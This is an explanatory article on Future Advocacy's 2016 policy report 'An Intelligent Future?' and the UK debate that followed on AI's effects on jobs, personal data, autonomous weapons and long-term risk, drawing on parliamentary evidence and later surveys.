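# Future Advocacy's report "An Intelligent Future?" on artificial intelligence in the UK

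## The report, its authors and its first readers

*An Intelligent Future? Maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks of artificial intelligence in the UK* is a policy report published in October 2016 by Future Advocacy, a think tank and consultancy in London. Its author, Olly Buston, founded and runs Future Advocacy. The report discusses what government should do as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy, and covers jobs, personal data and weapons, among other things. Buston was writing for ministers. About two weeks before the report appeared, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), had criticised the government for having no strategy for the skills and investment that AI would need.

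*An Intelligent Future?* argues that AI is developing fast and that over the coming years it will raise productivity, improve public services and help scientists make discoveries, but also badly disrupt the labour market. It also argues that worries about privacy and accountability will grow, because software will analyse personal data in increasingly sophisticated ways and machines may come to take military decisions that people take now. This rough outline comes from a page, also titled *An intelligent future?*, in the resources list of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The page also mentions a section on military uses of AI and a UK survey in which half the respondents supported a ban on such weapons.

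### The date

The report had come out by December 2016, not in 2017 as some references say. Buston refers to "our report, An Intelligent Future?" in "Artificial intelligence revolution", an article for Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. A note at the foot of the article calls the report new. The magazine's author page, Board Agenda's *Olly Buston*, dates the article to 13 December 2016 and describes the report as recently published.

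The PDF's web address, which survives in a later House of Commons Library briefing, narrows the date further. It contains the number 1477414774159. Computers often count time in milliseconds from the start of 1970, and read that way the number gives 25 October 2016, just before 6 p.m. in London. A longer identifier earlier in the address begins with 580f8f6c, which gives a time ten seconds earlier if read as a count of seconds in hexadecimal (base 16). Both figures probably come from a single upload, so they aren't independent evidence of the date, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the first number matches a date by coincidence.

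The best estimate is that the report was published in late October. Someone uploaded this copy of the file on 25 October, but its name ends in "-3", so there may have been earlier copies.

No 2017 edition of *An Intelligent Future?* has turned up, and one can only guess where that date came from. It may come from confusion with another Future Advocacy report, a constituency-by-constituency study of AI and jobs published in October 2017. Buston told a House of Lords committee on 14 November 2017 that the study had come out the month before, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The two reports are easy to mix up because they came from the same small organisation, cover similar subjects and each came out in an October.

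### Buston and Future Advocacy

Buston came to AI from campaigns against poverty and slavery. Board Agenda lists posts as senior advocacy officer for Oxfam International in Washington, Europe director of the anti-poverty group ONE for seven years, and director of Walk Free, which works against modern slavery. Buston also helped design Make Poverty History, the 2005 British campaign for debt relief, aid and fairer trade. *Olly Buston*, an undated biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, adds that the Oxfam job involved leading a global education campaign and that Buston had been an executive director of the Labour Party.

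None of this is technical work, and Buston's biographies do not explain the move to AI, but one can infer a reason. According to the ITU biography, Future Advocacy existed to work on some of the greatest challenges of the 21st century. Buston thought that AI might have a more profound effect than the industrial revolution, and in less time, as the Board Agenda article says. Anyone who believed that would have found it hard to exclude AI from those challenges. Ministers had also said so little about AI that a campaigner may have seen a chance for an outsider to help shape the debate.

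AI was never the organisation's only cause. A later biography, NFU's *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, describes seven years of policy work for the chef Jamie Oliver, including campaigns on food standards and junk food advertising to children. Future Advocacy's profile calls it a consultancy for research, advocacy and communications, and describes the deepfake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn that it made in 2019 to warn about misinformation. So its trade was drawing attention to a problem and then asking someone in power to act. The subtitle of the 2016 report suited that trade, and Buston kept using it. UK Parliament's transcript shows that Buston told the Lords a year later that Future Advocacy focused on "maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks" of AI.

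The source of the report's funding is unknown. A job-board profile of Future Advocacy lists the NHS, the Wellcome Trust and the World Wide Web Foundation among its research clients, but nothing connects any of them with this report. The biographies, Buston's article and the Stop Killer Robots page do not mention a co-author, an expert adviser or a launch event.

### British AI policy in the autumn of 2016

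That autumn, people used the term "AI" for fairly modest systems. The field was excited about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in a five-game match of the board game Go in March 2016, but AlphaGo could only play Go. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described the AI of the day as narrow and specific, and its everyday examples were voice recognition on phones and spam filters.

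The committee is a select committee, a group of MPs that takes evidence on a subject and reports to Parliament. The MPs had asked for a short statement of the evidence behind the government's policy on AI. The government was unable to produce one, so the MPs launched their own inquiry in March 2016. They received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind's offices in London.

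Their report of 12 October is polite but fairly damning. Ministers had promised a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems in March 2015, and a Digital Strategy that was due in January 2016, but neither had appeared. The UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body, had looked in 2014 at how a more automated labour market might develop. The committee found no indication that the government had engaged with that work, and in July 2016 the government announced that it would wind the body up. When the committee asked about the wider effects of AI on the economy and jobs, the government first responded with a list of experts and institutes that were discussing them, and did not include itself. When pressed, it accepted that it had a role in managing the risks.

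The MPs' main recommendation was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and encourage public discussion. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation covered the findings the same day under the headline *Government thinking on AI & robotics needs reboot* (2016).

Future Advocacy was one of the bodies that sent written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which drew on its submission twice. The Committee used its warning that self-driving cars could make the entire industry of professional drivers redundant, and its suggestion that schools should concentrate on abilities that machines would be slower to acquire, such as creativity, judgement and dealing with other people. Buston made both points again in Board Agenda that December, so they were clearly settled parts of the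 organisation's case.

Both citations, though, are to the earlier submission, so they do not count as a success for *An Intelligent Future?*. The committee had agreed its own report by 13 September, six weeks before Future Advocacy's PDF was uploaded.

Buston's report came too late for the committee but at a good time for the government's reply. The list of documents on UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page shows the sequence. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, wrote to the committee about the proposed commission on 21 October. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published an overview of AI for policy-makers on 9 November, and the government responded to the MPs on 16 January 2017. Future Advocacy's report thus arrived while officials were still forming their views, though it is impossible to tell whether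 Buston planned this.

The two reports covered much of the same ground. The MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had also worried about skills, privacy and decisions that nobody could explain or take responsibility for. One visible difference was in how the reports treated weapons. The committee heard from an organisation concerned about lethal autonomous weapons but left the subject out of its report's summary. Future Advocacy gave military uses their own section, accompanied by polling.

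### Who read it

The best evidence that people in Westminster used the report is a House of Commons Library briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and automation in the UK*. The Library provides impartial research to MPs and their staff, and MPs preparing for a debate often start with a briefing of this kind. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which advises both Houses, attributes the briefing to Points and colleagues and dates it to 2017. The briefing links to that year's Autumn Budget, which was held in November, so it must have come out at least a year after Future Advocacy's report.

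The Library linked to the report in at least six separate places, which is a lot for a report from a think tank of this size and about as often as it linked to the Government Office for Science's paper. Near the beginning, the report appears beside the committee's report and the Royal Society's report on machine learning, where a reader would expect general background. Further on, it appears next to a paper by the consultancy Accenture on AI and economic growth, and later still next to a Royal Society study of public views on machine learning and a *Times* article about technology experts who wanted a ban on killer robots. The Library seems to have used the report for claims about growth and public attitudes, perhaps including the polling on weapons, although the position of a link does not prove which sentence it supports.

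Other evidence of the report's influence is weaker. Stop Killer Robots listed the report because it contained material on military AI and a helpful survey figure. The coalition already opposed autonomous weapons, so the listing is some evidence that campaigners found the report useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

Press coverage is even harder to find. The only article known to discuss the report is the Board Agenda piece, which Buston wrote. It is still useful for showing how Buston presented the case to people who run companies. Buston first tells directors that AI will help them use resources more efficiently and build new kinds of business. Buston then warns them of the risks, partly by appealing to their self-interest. Companies that are open about how they use personal data will earn trust, Buston argues, while careless ones could turn the public against the technology. The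 article ends with practical questions for boards, such as how they will retrain employees whose work machines have taken over.

This article is an uncertain guide to the report. Buston attributes only one passage to *An Intelligent Future?*, a call for the government to commission detailed research into which jobs are most at risk, by sector, geography, age group and gender, and then to prepare a strategy for job losses. The rest is Buston's opinion seven weeks after the PDF went online. It probably overlaps a good deal with the report, but that is an assumption.

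Some of the report's early readers were well placed, but their citations don't show that it had influence. The Library's footnotes show that researchers thought it reasonable to point MPs to the report. There is no sign among these early readers of a minister or official doing what Future Advocacy had asked because of its request. The invitation to give evidence to the Lords in November 2017 is a better sign of Buston's standing, but it was the newer constituency study that caught people's attention there. Peter McOwan, a professor who appeared before the same committee, called its figures "my favourite piece of data" and remarked, in UK Parliament's transcript, on how interested people suddenly became once they could see the forecast for each MP's seat.

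## Jobs: the forecast and the dispute over it

*An Intelligent Future?* predicts that AI will badly disrupt the labour market, but it probably gives no figure of its own for the number of jobs affected. Neither Buston's article nor the report's other early readers quote one. The House of Commons Library linked to the report repeatedly, but referred MPs to other sources for job-loss figures, such as the accountancy firm PwC and the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne.

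That would fit the one request on jobs that Buston later attributed to the report, which was for government research into who was most at risk. The request is sensible if the existing forecasts are not detailed enough to act on.

The report's proposals for schools and training are also unknown, though Buston's evidence to the House of Lords a year later gives some idea of them. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Buston asked for a White Paper (a formal statement of government plans) on education. Buston wanted more science and maths, encouragement for girls to study them, and learning that continues through working life. Buston also argued that schools should start teaching creativity and resilience early, because these are hard to teach to a teenager and harder to teach to a 44-year-old.

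Most writing on automation at the time started from Frey and Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk. "High risk" means that a job is likely to be technically automatable, according to a model. Employers may choose not to automate it, and the figure doesn't count new jobs. Later researchers looked at the tasks within each job and mostly got lower numbers. PwC's figure for the UK, published in March 2017, was 30%. The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2019) cites 14% from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 7.4% from the Office for National Statistics, which put another 64.9% at medium risk. These studies cover different countries, so differences in method can't account for the whole gap.

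Employers' estimates were at the low end. In a poll reported in the RSA's *8 key takeaways from our new report on AI, robotics and automation* (2017), business leaders thought on average that 15% of the jobs in their organisations could be automated within ten years, and over a fifth expected none. *The prospects for skills and employment in an age of digital disruption* (Brown, Lloyd and Souto Otero, 2018) compares the rival claims about job losses and recommends caution in interpreting them. That caution seems right, because respectable estimates run from 7% to 47% and any conclusion based on just one of them could be far off.

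### The constituency study

In October 2017, Future Advocacy published some of the research it had asked ministers to do. *The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies* estimates the share of jobs at high risk in each parliamentary seat in England, Scotland and Wales. None of its figures come from the 2016 report.

*Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape* (Pick, Chowdhury and Buston, 2020), an update of the study, describes the method. For each constituency, Future Advocacy took the number of jobs in each sector from an ONS survey of employers and multiplied it by PwC's estimate of the share of that sector's jobs at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. It then added up the results and divided by the constituency's total number of jobs to get its score.

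The PwC rates are the ones that its economists Berriman and Hawksworth published in March 2017. Left Foot Forward, a political blog that covered the study, lists the highest: 56% for transport and storage, 46% for manufacturing and 44% for wholesale and retail. At the other end, Pick and colleagues give 17% for health and 8.5% for education. (They also put the number of health jobs at risk at 66,000, but 17% of their 3.9 million health jobs is about 660,000, so a zero seems to have gone missing.)

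To see how much one employer can matter, suppose that a constituency of 50,000 jobs, roughly the size Buston mentioned to the Lords, has 10,000 of them move from "other sectors" to a new freight hub. The job numbers below and the 25% rate for other sectors are invented.

| Sector | Risk rate | Jobs, no hub | At high risk | Jobs, with hub | At high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | 56% | 2,500 | 1,400 | 12,500 | 7,000 |
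| Manufacturing | 46% | 5,000 | 2,300 | 5,000 | 2,300 |
| Wholesale and retail | 44% | 8,000 | 3,520 | 8,000 | 3,520 |
| Health | 17% | 7,500 | 1,275 | 7,500 | 1,275 |
| Education | 8.5% | 5,000 | 425 | 5,000 | 425 |
| Other sectors | 25% | 22,000 | 5,500 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | | **50,000** | **14,420 (28.8%)** | **50,000** | **17,520 (35.0%)** |

The hub adds about six percentage points. In the actual study, the least and most exposed constituencies were only about 17 points apart, so a single large site could move a constituency far up the table.

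Hayes and Harlington, the west London seat of the then shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, had the highest share of jobs at high risk of automation because it contains Heathrow airport. According to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, 36,170 of the constituency's 92,150 jobs in 2015, or 39.3%, were at high risk. Crawley, home of Gatwick airport, came second with 37.8%, according to IFLScience's *These areas of the UK are most at risk from job automation*. Edinburgh South had the lowest share, 21.8%, which Left Foot Forward attributed to its many high-skill jobs.

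A serious weakness of the method is that all the variation between places comes from their mix of sectors. A pilot and a warehouse packer at Heathrow both count as transport workers and both get 56%. The survey also counts jobs where the employer is, so the score describes the airport's workforce, many of whom presumably live in other constituencies. The same sector can also differ a great deal from place to place. Pick and colleagues give the example of Japan, whose mix of sectors is fairly similar to the UK's. PwC put only 21% of Japanese jobs at high risk, partly because shop workers there spend more time on management tasks. Retail may well differ between Kensington and Wrexham too, and the study cannot detect that.

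The 2020 update shows how easily the ranking can change. It kept PwC's rates but used job counts for 2018, and Heywood and Middleton in Greater Manchester came top, with 39%. Differences between types of place are also smaller than the ranking suggests. Small towns averaged 29.6% and the biggest cities 27.2%, a small gap for a model this rough. The gap was somewhat larger for the 24 "red wall" seats, which the Conservatives had just won from Labour in the north of England, the Midlands and north Wales. These seats averaged 32%, against 27% nationally.

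Some press coverage dropped the qualifications. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* presented an estimate of what machines might be able to do as a prediction of what would happen. Buston was more careful, and told the Lords that it would be "meaningless" to stop at the ranking. The study was meant to start conversations in each constituency with the people who hire and fire workers and buy software.

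### The argument in the House of Lords

The Lords' select committee on AI heard Buston on 14 November 2017, alongside Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, and Henrietta Moore, an anthropologist at University College London. Buston accepted that nobody knew whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, but worried about where the losses would fall. Many of the most exposed constituencies were in the north and the Midlands, which had already been through one industrial decline. Buston suggested that Brexit and Donald Trump's election were partly reactions against automation.

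Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, said people had issued "bloodcurdling warnings" about machines and work ever since the threshing machine. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted in 1949 that computers in factories would bring a cruel industrial revolution, and a commission had told President Johnson much the same in 1964. Ridley argued that employment had risen throughout and asked why this time should be different.

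Buston suggested in reply that fascism, communism and the Second World War had grown partly out of the inequalities of the Industrial Revolution, which had upset an earlier equilibrium. Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century, and Buston admitted that the reply might be "quite a weak answer". The answer was weak, but Ridley's history does not settle the dispute either, because total employment can rise while particular towns lose their work for a generation. The Bishop of Oxford, who had spent years in Yorkshire communities recovering from the loss of mining and steel, found the uneven spread of the damage the most disturbing part of the evidence.

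Susskind had a better reply to Ridley. When machines took over physical work, people moved into mental work, but this time machines would be able to do many of the new jobs too. Susskind expected the 2020s to be a decade of "redeployment rather than unemployment", with far less for people to do from the 2030s or 2040s. The change would affect office workers and professionals as much as manual workers.

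Susskind also attacked the kind of forecast the constituency study depends on, calling many predictions of job losses "entirely unreliable". Forecasters list the tasks people do now and ask which of them a machine could copy. Susskind's objection was that patients go to surgeons because they want health, which a machine might provide without surgery. This is a good objection to PwC's percentages, but it also applies to Susskind's own forecast, since nobody can list the jobs of the 2040s, let alone show that machines will do them better. Buston defended the forecasts by saying that talk of a whole new society means little to a 55-year-old lorry driver who wants to know what will happen to the job.

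Moore thought the forecasts "evidence light" but worth using for want of anything better, and praised Buston's attention to particular places. Moore mainly objected that everyone was counting jobs. Moore estimated that at least 10 million people in Britain were already in very insecure work, and thought the quality of work was likely to get worse. If machines did raise productivity, the country would have to decide who owned them and who got the money. Moore suggested that people who did not own the robots might still receive a dividend from them, perhaps through a national wealth fund.

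Five weeks later the historian David Edgerton, of King's College London, told the committee that the discussion had started in the wrong place. He argued that once people treat one technique as the driver of social change, experts in that technique become the authorities on society, although many others know more about how economies develop. He read out a speech about machines taking over human judgement, then revealed that Harold Wilson had given it in 1963. Societies invent far more techniques than they can use and have to reject most of them, so they partly choose the future of work.

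Edgerton's point counts against Future Advocacy's map, which doesn't account for choices by employers, unions or governments. It counts less against the 2016 recommendation, since finding out who is at risk helps make those choices possible. The committee took a middle position. In its 2018 report, it expected AI to improve many jobs, remove many and create many others, and called for large public spending on retraining, according to SCL's *AI*.

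### Too few robots

In September 2019 the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee concluded that Britain's problem was having too few robots. In 2015 Britain had 10 robots for every million hours worked, while Japan had 167. In 2017 Britain received 0.6% of the world's shipments of industrial robots. The MPs blamed this partly on managers who did not see what automation could do and on workers' lack of digital skills. They feared that firms would take jobs and investment abroad if British productivity fell further behind.

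Future Advocacy did not really disagree. Pick and colleagues repeated the point a few months later, citing 33 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing jobs in the UK and 150 in Germany. This fits poorly with their estimate that 46% of those UK manufacturing jobs are at high risk. If British factories are so slow to buy robots that already exist, many of the jobs modelled as automatable will last for years, though they may then disappear because the factory has lost its customers.

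However, the committee's conclusion has limited relevance to AI, because the MPs had deliberately looked at physical automation and left the wider role of AI to the Lords. An office worker can start using a chatbot immediately, without the capital, floor space and installation that a factory robot needs.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts of 2017 ran to the early 2030s, so there is now some evidence to compare with them. This evidence is easy to misread because the largest numbers measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), an account of a briefing for parliamentarians, gives the example of a paralegal, for whom AI can draft case summaries but has little part in face-to-face interviews. About 70% of UK roles have some exposure on this definition, but a worker in one of them may end up with a better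 job, a worse one or none.

AI's reported effects on jobs so far are smaller than estimates of what it could automate. A 2026 government assessment estimates that current AI could automate between 10% and 30% of jobs, according to City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April 2026 survey of 506 employers in which 15% said that AI was mainly replacing workers in their organisation and 54% said that it was mainly assisting them. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, reports that half of small and medium-sized firms use AI, with limited effect so far on how many people they employ.

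On total employment, Ridley's scepticism has held up better than the headlines of 2017. But that may be partly because firms have done little with the technology. The business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). McDougall added that a firm could get to grips with AI one week and find a couple of months later that a new model had overturned what it had learned. With the technology changing this quickly, a survey from the spring of 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

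Hiring gives more cause for concern. City AM cites research, quoted by the Bank of England, which found that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations were about 5.5% lower than expected by mid-2025. The gap is modest and depends on how well the researchers estimated the expected level. It also measures advertised jobs, not dismissals. Still, one would expect AI to affect hiring first, since it is easier to leave a post unfilled than to make someone redundant.

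The people most affected would be those looking for a first job. Peter Cheese, who heads the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, told the CPA UK briefing that organisations were changing from a triangle, with many junior staff at the bottom, to a diamond, with most people in the middle. Counts of jobs lost to AI do not include graduates who are never hired. *Skills Imperative 2035*, from the education researchers at NFER, calls for more help for workers in high-risk occupations to change career and for young people competing for entry-level posts. When Buston appeared before the Lords in 2017, Lord Giddens said that students were investing £50,000 for jobs that might not exist later.

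Moore's concern about the quality of work also has some support. The Institute for the Future of Work surveyed 5,000 UK workers and found that AI made their work more intense, according to its summary. A forecast of job numbers would not include this harm.

Public opinion has changed much more than employment has. In Future Advocacy's 2017 poll, only 7% of people were very or fairly worried that a machine might replace them, and Buston told the Lords that 28% worried about job losses in their area. In the King's College survey, 69% were worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the rise can't be measured exactly, but wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

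### Does the old map still hold?

The 2017 study looks wrong about which workers AI would affect first. PwC's figures, which the think tank Autonomy reproduces in *Automation and the future*, put 46% of the least educated workers at high risk and only 12% of graduates, with men (35%) more exposed than women (26%). In March 2024, IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* found that back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs were the most exposed, and that women would suffer significantly more. Future Advocacy's total in 2020 had also been 8 million, but mostly for different reasons and different people. The 2026 assessment that City AM describes goes further and finds that higher-skilled roles are more likely to be affected than manual ones, so the professional jobs that made Edinburgh South look so safe would now be a reason to consider it exposed.

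The old industrial towns could still lose office jobs. Pick and colleagues count 4,500 people in business administration and support services in Heywood and Middleton, more than work in its shops. Buston had warned the Lords that call centres, which employed about a million people, many of them in former industrial areas, might cut jobs quickly once the software was good enough. A method that gives every job in a sector the same rate cannot capture this kind of detail.

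Exposure is also a poor guide to how well a place will cope. IFOW found that regions with greater "readiness" for AI saw more new jobs when employers automated. According to research published by the UK government, rapid growth in AI may deepen existing regional differences in access to the education people need. A redundant analyst in London can probably find another employer within commuting distance, but a payroll clerk in Clwyd South may not. The machines PwC had in mind may also be late. Cheese expected robotics to affect manual work on a very different timetable from office software, and the early 2030s are still some years away. So the map may be roughly right about which places will struggle, although it was wrong about which jobs would come under pressure first.

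Finding out would require tracking jobs by occupation and place over several years, and *An Intelligent Future?* asked ministers to fund something close to that. Ministers were slow to act. When an MP asked in December 2017 for a formal assessment of automation's effect on regional economies, the minister Claire Perry replied by describing plans to make the UK a global centre for AI (Parallel Parliament, *Automation*, 2017). In July 2025 another MP asked whether the government had estimated how many jobs AI could cost. Feryal Clark answered that it was planning for "a range of plausible outcomes" and watching the data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government has since set up a Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effect on jobs, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan says in ISER's announcement.

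## Data, weapons, long-term risk and the call for a national strategy

The only recommendation known to have been quoted from *An Intelligent Future?* is the one on jobs. The report's proposals on data, weapons, long-term risk and national strategy are unknown. The closest substitute is Buston's evidence to the House of Lords in November 2017, though some of its ideas may be newer than the report.

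### Personal data and accountability

The report claimed that worries about privacy would grow as software got better at analysing personal data. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told MPs in May 2016 that better analysis extracts more information from each record, so "there is less privacy from the same amount of shared data" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). For example, a person reading a year of shopping records that a customer had agreed to share would learn little, but software that has compared them with millions of others might infer a pregnancy or an illness that the customer never mentioned.

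Some older protections, such as bans on asking for certain personal information, are weaker when software can infer the answer from other data. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the Lords in 2017 that car insurers could no longer ask about gender, although companies would love more data to sort customers more finely. Peter McOwan added, according to the UK Parliament's transcript, that a company could send data abroad, process it there in ways that British law forbids and perhaps bring the results back.

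Accountability is a separate problem, because even a company that obtained its data fairly may be unable to explain what its software did with them. The MP Graham Stringer asked how anyone could control a system without knowing how it reached its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle" and said it mattered who could understand the system, whether its programmers, its users or the general public. The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, suggested that people might not need to follow the algorithm if they could trust an independent check on it. Cotton-Barratt agreed this would help, but thought few people were working on it.

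Strict rules on explanation could also do harm, for example by denying patients an opaque system that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. Cotton-Barratt accepted that some people would trade explanation for accuracy, though perhaps others should be unhappy about it. The public seems to judge case by case. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), nine in ten people saw benefits in using AI to detect the risk of cancer. But in NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence*, a survey from late 2024, 31% preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and many wanted humans to stay accountable, especially in justice and welfare.

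Buston's remedy was a "new deal on data" between governments, businesses and citizens. People tick a box without reading the form, and companies know this. Buston wanted people to consent to specific uses for specific periods instead, though he admitted that this could become horribly time-consuming without software to manage it. A more basic problem is that nobody can give informed consent to an inference they haven't thought of. Narrower consent would also limit access to data, and Buston told the same hearing that poor access to good data might be slowing the adoption of AI.

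British law has focused more on automated decisions than on the inferences behind them. The European rules that applied from 2018 generally barred organisations from leaving a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, entirely to a machine, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by other laws. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Organisations may now automate such decisions for most purposes if they tell the person affected and let them put their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

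A rejected applicant can therefore appeal to a person, but that person may not understand the software any better than the applicant does. The safeguards also apply only where a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". If a clerk approves hundreds of automated refusals a day, whether the safeguards apply depends on whether that counts as meaningful involvement. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have also spent years arguing about the word "meaningful".

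### Autonomous weapons

Future Advocacy's survey found that 50% of respondents supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The pollster, sample and question wording are unknown. How the other respondents answered is also unknown, so the 50% could mean an even split or a comfortable lead over a much smaller group of opponents.

Other polls make the comfortable lead more likely. In 2013 YouGov found 44% of British adults in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons and 27% against, with the rest unsure. A 2018 Ipsos poll published by Amnesty International found that 54% in the UK opposed such weapons. These polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 71% were concerned about autonomous weapons and 72% about driverless cars, so some of the unease may be about machines acting alone rather than killing.

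Richard Moyes made the case for a ban to MPs in May 2016. He was managing partner of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. The Ministry of Defence had said that its weapons would always be under "human control", a phrase Moyes thought too vague to be much use. A commander might choose one object for a weapon to hit, or name a type of object and a small area in which to look for it. A commander might also give the weapon a broad list of target types and let it search a large area for a long time, without being able to predict where it would strike. A human is arguably in control in all three cases, but to very different degrees. Moyes used the term "meaningful human control" to call for governments to debate where along this range to draw the line.

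The laws of war require a commander to judge whether each attack is proportionate. Moyes argued that a commander can do this for a few vehicles parked close together, but if one launch can cover vehicles scattered across several towns, the attack is too large for the commander to know enough about the surroundings. He said that stretching the idea of an attack in this way would stretch the structure of the law itself.

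Moyes also worried that weapons software that selected human targets by appearance or behaviour would reduce people to data points. Moyes said many people feel revulsion at the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill. Cotton-Barratt was less sure about a ban but suggested that machines taking lives might be a natural "bright line" that a society might do better not to cross, even if crossing it looked useful in the short term.

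The government replied that existing humanitarian law was enough. Campaigners sometimes underrate this argument. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon is used, and better sensors may reduce harm to civilians. Moyes accepted that computers could make force more accurate, as long as a human chose the target, and saw little wrong with a weapon that switched itself off if it detected a red cross on a nearby vehicle. A badly drafted ban might also prohibit that kind of weapon.

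Another problem is that some countries would ignore a ban. In Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an MP pointed out that the 2025 strategic defence review expected Britain's competitors not to keep to common ethical standards. Moyes's partial answer was that governments already interpret the existing law differently, and a specific rule would give them a common standard, influence what companies develop and stigmatise violations. That would probably restrain only some governments. This is still a reason to have the rule, but it won't reassure a defence minister who is planning for the rest.

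Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, another gap that Moyes mentioned in passing. A police force could use the same technology in peacetime. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons would then conflict with the right to life, which permits lethal force only as a last resort.

The UK's official wording on autonomous weapons has loosened since 2016. The government used to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The defence minister Baroness Goldie later told peers only that the UK did not use lethal systems without "context appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK, which campaigns in support of the United Nations, objected that this allowed the government to decide that some contexts needed no human involvement. When the phrase became formal policy in 2022, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* carried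 a more favourable response from British campaigners, who welcomed the recognition that there was a limit but complained about the lack of detail.

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee welcomed the government's commitment to responsible AI but had heard that the Ministry of Defence lacked capability in software and data, according to Wired-Gov. The committee wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons and proposed one, which Technology's Legal Edge reproduces in *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024). Under this definition, a system is fully autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find, choose and lethally attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

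The change of government in 2024 seems to have altered little, as Labour appears to be relying on the same humanitarian law that the Conservatives thought sufficient. Article 36 (2024) described the outgoing Conservatives as constructive in international discussions but opposed to new law. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, Labour's armed forces minister, told MPs that Britain would build networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems and would always comply with humanitarian law.

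The UN talks in Geneva have moved slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block an agreement. In 2016 Moyes hoped that a formal group of government experts would start work the following year, and it did. Its members later gave themselves until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. There was still no treaty in September 2025, when the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025).

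### Long-term risk

Long-term risk here means severe harm from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. *An Intelligent Future?* probably did not treat it as a main theme. The summary on the Stop Killer Robots site does not mention it, and Buston did not raise it with the Lords a year later.

Others had already raised the subject with Parliament. The Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two like-minded organisations sent joint written evidence to the MPs' 2016 inquiry, and Cotton-Barratt appeared in person. Cotton-Barratt reported that in several surveys the average AI expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. Cotton-Barratt added that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it, but also know it better than outsiders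 do.

The scientists who gave evidence just before were much more dismissive. Stringer had apologised for asking them about *Terminator*. Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society, said nothing like that would trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth.

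Cotton-Barratt's advice did not depend on the surveys being right. Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for Parliament to settle the long-term questions, but that MPs should write rules that would still work if AI became far more powerful, because rules tend to stick. Research on how to control such powerful systems was more urgent. Cotton-Barratt would have considered such research premature for most technologies that did not yet exist, and made an exception for AI only because it might transform society so completely. Reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard to make machines act in line with human interests.

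Ten years on, Jennings's confidence looks misplaced. A later UK government paper on future risks noted that debate had intensified over whether and when general AI might arrive. It also said that AI agents would need better reasoning, planning and memory to do more than basic tasks without supervision. By 2026 they could do much more. None of this proves that the dangers are as great as the Oxford and Cambridge researchers feared, but a minister could no longer tell Parliament that the question was one for future generations.

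The government now does some of this work itself. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise its focus on crime and national security. Nine of its staff served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that British universities led the world in this small field, but Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

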